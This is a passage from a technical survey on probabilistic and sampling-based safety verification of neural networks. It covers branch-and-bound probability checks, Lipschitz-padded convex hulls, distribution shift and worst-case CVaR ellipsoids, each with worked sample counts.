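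BaB-prob, a program by Wang and Tsiotras, splits on whether a neuron receives a negative or a nonnegative value, not on the network's inputs. The neuron's ReLU operation is linear in either case, so the whole network becomes linear once every neuron's sign is fixed. The process must end because the number of neurons is finite.

BaB-prob and PV were each given two minutes per image to determine whether the correct class stayed ahead of one rival with probability at least 95 percent when the image was noisy. For an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob decided all 30 images, in 0.25 seconds on average, while PV decided a third of them. The better of BaB-prob's two versions decided 57 percent of images for a network with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, and 33 percent for the hardest network trained on colour photographs, which have 3,072 inputs. PV did better on ACAS Xu, which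 has only five inputs, deciding 92 percent of cases while BaB-prob decided 48 percent.

However, the β term returns in these experiments. Each region is now a set of inputs that satisfies many linear inequalities, and its probability is hard to compute in high dimensions, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from 100,000 samples. They report confidence above 99.99 percent in over 99.5 percent of decisions, but this figure is approximate. Their formula applies to a single check, whereas the program checks after every split until the estimate passes the threshold.

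If a confidence below 100 percent is acceptable, running the network directly is much simpler. An engineer who runs it on 180 noisy images and sees no errors can certify 95 percent safety at 99.99 percent confidence. Wang and Tsiotras used sampling to check their program, treating SAVER's estimates as the correct answers for 60 small networks. BaB-prob and PV both gave the same answers as SAVER for all 60.

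### From most outputs to all

An engineer may want to enclose every output that a network can produce from a bounded set of inputs. Samples alone can't guarantee this. For example, three ReLU neurons can produce a function that is zero everywhere except on an interval of width 10⁻⁶, where it rises to 1 and falls back. If 324 inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, there is a 99.97 percent chance that they all miss this interval. Every sampled output would then be zero, so no method that uses only the samples could distinguish this function from one that is always zero.

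The spike needs a slope of two million to reach 1. If the slope never exceeds 10, a spike of this width can rise by at most 0.000005. In general, if a network has Lipschitz constant L, two of its outputs are never farther apart than L times the distance between their inputs.

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, use a Lipschitz constant L to enclose all the outputs. They compute the convex hull of the sampled outputs, the smallest convex set that contains them, and add every point within τ of it. If every possible input is within τ/L of a sampled one, every output is within τ of a sampled output and so lies inside the enlarged hull.

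A covering argument gives the number of samples. For one input, uniform between 0 and 1, with L = 10 and τ = 0.1, the range splits into 100 cells of width 0.01. The chance that M samples leave at least one cell empty is at most 100 × 0.99^M, which falls below 10⁻⁵ at 1,604 samples. If every cell contains a sample, the padded hull contains every output. This removes the tolerance ε from the guarantee, but not β. The same argument requires 207,223 samples for two inputs, which give 10,000 cells, and about 345 billion for five.

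Lew and colleagues state their theorem with a weaker condition, that the samples cover the boundary of the input set. This is enough for a one-to-one function with as many outputs as inputs, because the outermost outputs then come from boundary inputs. For a general network, the samples have to cover the interior as well. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. On the interval from −1 to 1, the two boundary points both give the output 1. A hull built from them with a padding of 0.1 covers only outputs from 0.9 to 1.1, while the true outputs extend down to 0.

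Lew and colleagues estimated the reachable sets of a two-state system whose controller had two layers of five neurons. With 1,000 samples, the convex hull was more accurate than an enclosing ball and took about as long to compute. The guarantee requires a valid L, which an engineer can compute from the weights of a moderately sized network. Without L, they prove only that the hull approaches the right set as the number of samples grows.

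### When the actual inputs differ from the sampled ones

A padded hull that contains every output remains valid for any distribution on the same input set, but the guarantee for a sampled ball can fail when the distribution changes. Suppose the error in the taxiing aircraft's position estimate is Gaussian in simulation, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. An engineer draws 225 samples for a tolerance of 5 percent and centres the interval at 0. The largest sampled error is typically about 2.96 metres, so the interval misses only 0.3 percent of errors.

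If a misaligned camera then adds 2 metres to every estimate, an error falls outside the interval whenever its random part exceeds 0.96 metres. This happens in 16.9 percent of cases, more than three times the tolerance. With a shift of 1 metre, 2.5 percent of errors fall outside, which is within the tolerance only because the interval was wider than necessary.

A small shift can have a large effect if it changes many inputs in the same direction. For example, if a margin gives 784 pixels equal weight w, and each pixel has independent noise of standard deviation σ, then the margin has a standard deviation of 28wσ. Brightening every pixel by σ/20 moves the margin by 39.2wσ, or 1.4 times its standard deviation.

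The engineer can allow for small differences between the sampled and actual input distributions by tightening the tolerance. If the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most κ, a ball certified for a tolerance of ε − κ meets the tolerance ε on the actual inputs. But κ grows quickly as the mean shifts. For a single Gaussian input, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives κ = 0.02, and a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.38.

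Anderson and Sojoudi's remedy applies when the engineer can list a finite number of possible distributions, such as one for each type of weather. The engineer samples from each distribution and fits a single ball around all the outputs, so that the certificate holds for every distribution. For any one distribution, the samples from the others act as fixed convex constraints, which do not affect the scenario theorem. With K distributions, the engineer uses β/K in place of β for each. For a disk with ε = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁵ and three distributions, this takes 348 samples from each, compared with 324 for a single distribution.

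The resulting ball also covers every mixture of the listed distributions, because a mixture's violation probability is a weighted average of their violation probabilities. It may fail for a distribution that is not a mixture of them, such as noise with a strength between two listed levels.

### One ellipsoid for a family of distributions

A guarantee can cover an infinite family of input distributions if they share the same mean and covariance. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) covers all such distributions by limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Given a loss that is positive when a requirement fails, CVaR is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases. If this average is at most zero, the requirement fails with probability at most ε, so the chance constraint holds. The limit on CVaR also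 restricts how severe the failures can be on average.

For an ellipsoid, the worst-case CVaR of the squared distance (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) is n/ε. The squared distance has an average of n for every distribution in the family. If its average over the worst ε share of cases were more than n/ε, that share alone would push the overall average above n. Some distributions reach this limit.

Kishida proves that this gives the same input ellipsoid as Chebyshev's inequality. The semidefinite program of Fazlyab and colleagues then gives the output ellipsoid, with the same amount of computation. For ellipsoids, the guarantee about severity is new. The method also accepts other input shapes, such as polytopes. Covering the whole family of distributions makes the input ellipsoid larger. With two inputs and ε = 0.1, it extends 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.1 if the input is known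 to be Gaussian.

Kishida tested a digit classifier with 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons at ε = 0.2. The inputs came from six distributions with the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The classifier was right in at least 97 percent of cases for five distributions and in 94.3 percent for Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. All six error rates are well below the 20 percent allowed. But for the t-distribution, the average margin in the worst fifth of cases was −0.092, and the certificate is supposed to guarantee that such averages are nonnegative. This may not be a contradiction, because the certificate treats each rival digit separately, while the measured margin is over the closest rival.

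The method does not cover the misaligned camera, because a shift changes the mean. It also excludes SAVER's Cauchy inputs, which have no covariance. But a larger input ellipsoid is enough if the covariance stays the same and the mean moves by at most a known distance m, measured in the same weighted distance. By the triangle inequality, an ellipsoid of radius √(n/ε) + m around the old mean still contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε. For two inputs with ε = 0.05 and m = 2, the radius increases from 6.3 to 8.3.
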